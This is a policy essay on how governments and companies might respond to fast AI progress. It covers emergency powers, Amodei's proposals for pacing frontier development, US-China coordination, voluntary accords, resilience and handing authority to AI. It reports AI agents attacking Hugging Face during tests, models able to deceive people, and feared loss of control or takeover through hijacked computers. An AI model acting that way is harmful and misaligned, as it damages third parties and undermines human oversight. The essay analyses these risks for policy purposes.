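If California passes an AI law next year, companies may not have to obey it until January 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI systems will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. People who believe this forecast will want governments to act before there is proof of serious harm, while those who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did will worry more about rules for dangers that never arise.

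### Preparing powers before anyone needs them

Chan and colleagues want governments to start now on the work that takes a long time, and to adopt the strongest measures only once the evidence justifies them. They think there is a serious possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years, and that AI would then advance too quickly for normal policymaking to keep up.

A legislature following this advice might let officials limit how much more capable a company's models may become within a set period. Officials could also agree with data centre owners on how to pause particular automated research jobs without shutting down everything else. Chan and colleagues also recommend war games and emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control over AI systems.

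The arguments for acting early are most persuasive for defences that depend on physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. If a government waited for the virus to appear before preparing, the virus would spread while people were still making and delivering the vaccine.

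If the forecast is wrong, unused powers do fairly little harm. But officials may use them for other purposes, as they did with export law in the Fable case, and Chan and colleagues themselves warn about abuse. Someone also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Even METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic left room for doubt, so a government that waits for clear proof could easily wait too long.

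### Slowing down by agreement

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI. It did not propose pausing immediately. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

Such an agreement would have to include several well-funded companies in more than one country. They would need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The hardest part is that each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Satellite photos can reveal a missile silo, but they show little about whether a data centre is training a new model or streaming films. Anthropic cites the treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their intermediate-range missiles as proof that countries can verify difficult agreements, but adds that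 such arrangements took decades to build. One company could pause without an agreement, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which company was in the lead.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more urgent case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

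That period runs from March to September 2027, so people will soon be able to judge part of the forecast. Even if agents don't do what Amodei described by then, his forecast could still be right, because he was predicting what they could do, and companies may prevent them from doing it.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
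2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help with this, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

A common objection to a slowdown is that nobody knows what to do with the extra time. Amodei accepts that this was a good objection in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and act over long periods, so researchers can study the behaviour that worries them. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His answer is reasonable, but he doesn't estimate how much safety research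 an extra year would allow.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of AI progress generally. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June statement unless he meant an indefinite halt or a pause that nobody could verify. But he also objected that a pause would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build it first.

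Others want to go further. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that its attempt to lead by example also draws other companies into a race. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Governments could develop ways to check compliance with a slowdown agreement before deciding whether to make one, so this request is more limited than a call for a slowdown.

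### Would China slow down too?

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposes a moratorium because he thinks China would overtake the United States. A rough comparison supports his worry. Chan and colleagues cite a May estimate that the best models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed models. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If American companies slowed down that much while Chinese companies kept going, the lead could disappear well before the extra time ran out.

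The comparison leaves out that trailing companies learn from the leaders, so a slower leader might slow its followers too. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls in place, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up. But that makes an agreement harder for Beijing to accept. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The full title of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem.

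Some people in China share the fear of losing control. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the piece did not call for slowing down and may not signal a change of policy. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which suggests that Chinese companies are unlikely to slow down voluntarily.

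China's government also plans to pass AI laws faster. Its ministries issued rules for generative AI in four months, but the State Council, China's cabinet, put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then left it out in 2025. Even a quick law would not be an agreement to slow down, because a company could meet strict safety standards and still improve its models as fast as it liked. But China's existing rules contradict President Trump's claim, in a November CBS interview, that "China has no guardrails".

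### Leaving it to the companies

In WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), former White House adviser David Sacks responded to Amodei's September essay by telling AI companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that caution was in their own interest because they would face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Johnson also wanted companies to take the lead.

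Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks people exaggerate the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. If he is right, there is little need to slow down.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has pushed for government guardrails, though people sometimes group him with those who want the government to stay out. He also thinks companies can start slowing down without the government. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026) reports that he told his staff in September that OpenAI might slow down by itself. A few days later he agreed with Amodei that companies "need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in outside evaluators too.

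Companies do sometimes hold back. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September. But two weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that companies were raising money to build faster while their leaders called for a slowdown. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but his company xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

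On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists several executives who attended but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

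These are sensible precautions, but companies still choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. Evan Greer, who directs the campaign group Fight for the Future, says in TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* that the industry cannot be trusted to regulate itself. The problem would remain even if every executive were honest, because a company that delays a model loses sales to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer internet. The threat of lawsuits only partly corrects this, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

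According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories left open whether to turn their promises into law later. A legislature could then specify who appoints the auditors and what happens to a company that ignores them.

### Has Trump changed his position?

At first, Trump rejected new rules altogether. On 10 September he told reporters he had no concerns about how fast AI was advancing. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The same day, in a call to Huang in front of a conference audience, he called the warnings a hoax. Later that month, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with the attitude of China's leader, Xi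 Jinping.

He has softened since then. According to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he said in early November, after the accord, that he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work on them with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. On 20 November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to create "joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's published record of the meeting gives little more detail. The two governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

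Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He now accepts voluntary promises at home and some cooperation with China, but he has not backed a binding federal safety law. He still thinks whoever wins the AI race wins everything, and that belief makes almost any delay look dangerous.

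He is right that the government already has considerable power, as Anthropic discovered in June. But an export order only stops foreigners from using a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own tests. Criminal law usually applies only after an attack.

### Making the damage easier to survive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend that governments focus on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose limiting control of powerful models to a few organizations, because a single failure could then affect everyone who depends on those models.

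A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the sender wants to advertise shoes or steal a password, so developers can't stop email scams just by training models to refuse. But an email provider can filter the message, and a bank can question an unusual payment. These defences work whether the scammer used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all.

The hard cases are harms that happen too fast to respond to or can't be undone. Project Glasswing gave organisations early access to Mythos Preview to secure their software, and in the first weeks the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic says fixing them fast enough then became the difficulty. Finding a flaw doesn't protect a hospital until it installs the repair. In an epidemic, the deaths are permanent even if society recovers.

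Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy only partly depends on their forecast. Better disease monitoring would save lives even if nobody used AI to design a virus, and Chan and colleagues also recommend spending on medical defences. The main disagreement is over whether resilience would be enough if progress became very fast. Narayanan accepts that his framework might not hold after a sudden change, such as AI systems improving themselves.

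### Harari's ban on counterfeit people

Yuval Noah Harari wants governments to ban AI systems from posing as human beings, a rule that doesn't depend on a forecast of how AI will develop. At a UN conference in Geneva in 2023, he compared fake people to fake money, which governments punish severely because otherwise nobody would trust banknotes. He would still let AI systems teach or give medical advice if they identified themselves as AI. He worries that democracy depends on conversation, and that people can't hold a useful public debate if many participants are programs pretending to be people.

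Parts of this ban are already law. The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to identify themselves unless it is obvious what they are, and since 2019 California has banned using undisclosed bots to mislead people into buying things or to influence their votes.

Agents that send email make the ban harder to write. If a woman's agent drafts a message and she approves it, most people would say the message was from her. If the agent answers 40 messages in her name while she sleeps, the recipients may reasonably feel deceived. The ban is also difficult to enforce when the operator is abroad. A website could require proof that every user is human, but this might expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. The ban still seems worthwhile for companies and political campaigns that a court can reach, though it would do little about agents that break into computers.

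### Acting too early or too late

| | AI progress is slow | AI progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments act too early** | Companies pay to prevent dangers that don't appear. Some useful products arrive late, and small companies struggle with the paperwork. Legislators can repeal the rules. | Some rules address the wrong danger, but inspectors are already at work and officials have powers they can redirect. |
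| **Governments act too late** | People suffer avoidable harm for several more years, for example from unfair hiring software. Courts and legislators can repair some of it. | An attack or a loss of control may happen before anyone has the power to prevent it, and people may not be able to undo the damage. |

Suppose that acting early costs C if progress is slow, and that acting late causes an extra loss of L if progress is fast. If p is the probability of fast progress, acting early is better on average when

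p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If L is ten times C, acting early makes sense whenever the chance of fast progress is above about 9%. Ege Erdil's 20% chance of explosive progress before 2029 and Daniel Kokotajlo's higher estimate are both above that, so both would support acting early. But if early action would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises to about 29%, and waiting would be better on Erdil's forecast.

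Nobody knows the real values of C and L. Someone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss can use this formula to justify any precaution against it, however unlikely the danger, which is a good reason not to rely on the formula too heavily. Delay also does irreversible harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

The formula is more useful for comparing policies. Training inspectors and collecting data on automated research cost little, so they make sense even if fast progress is fairly unlikely. They also help governments estimate p. A long slowdown by one country costs far more and may achieve less, so it needs much stronger evidence. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, the think tank RAND reaches a similar conclusion about American strategy. Because nobody knows how the next few years will go, RAND recommends spending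 money now to keep as many options open as possible.

### Handing over a task or handing over authority

In November 2026 AI leaders argued about the more basic question of whether people should ever let AI systems make decisions for society. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises a 25 November Axios report that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei believed humanity would, and should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. A few days before the Axios report, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, had rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch".

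Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints, he wrote that supporters of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions. He argued that people should not give up self-government for efficiency, even if those supporters were right, and that the same applies to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting AI systems do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

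This argument will still apply if AI systems become much better at governing than people are, because it doesn't depend on them making bad decisions. Voters who freely chose the handover would still take away later voters' right to govern themselves if those later voters couldn't reverse it.

Some of Amodei's earlier remarks are less clear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that his reply did not address them. In February he said that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That could simply mean letting a machine do a dangerous job that it does more safely than a person. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order people around. That prediction does describe AI having authority over people, but it doesn't necessarily mean he recommends it.

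The distinction between tasks and authority is easy to apply at the extremes but harder in between. If a city council sets a budget and asks an AI system to plan the bus timetable, it has handed over a task. It has handed over authority if the system decides whether to spend the money on buses or care homes and the council can't overrule it. But suppose the council can overrule the system and hasn't done so for six years. The staff who used to plan the budget have left, and nobody remembers how to do it. The council never voted to give up its authority and still has it on paper.

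Research on human oversight gives good reason to expect cases like this, because people often stop checking a system that is usually right. A council could guard against this by keeping staff who can still draw up a budget and by making the system's role expire unless councillors vote to renew it.

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case, because an AI system given the task of designing a new model also influences what that model will try to do. Amodei has said he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive generations of leading models by itself. He has also said that "we may want limits" on the practice, but not where those limits should be.
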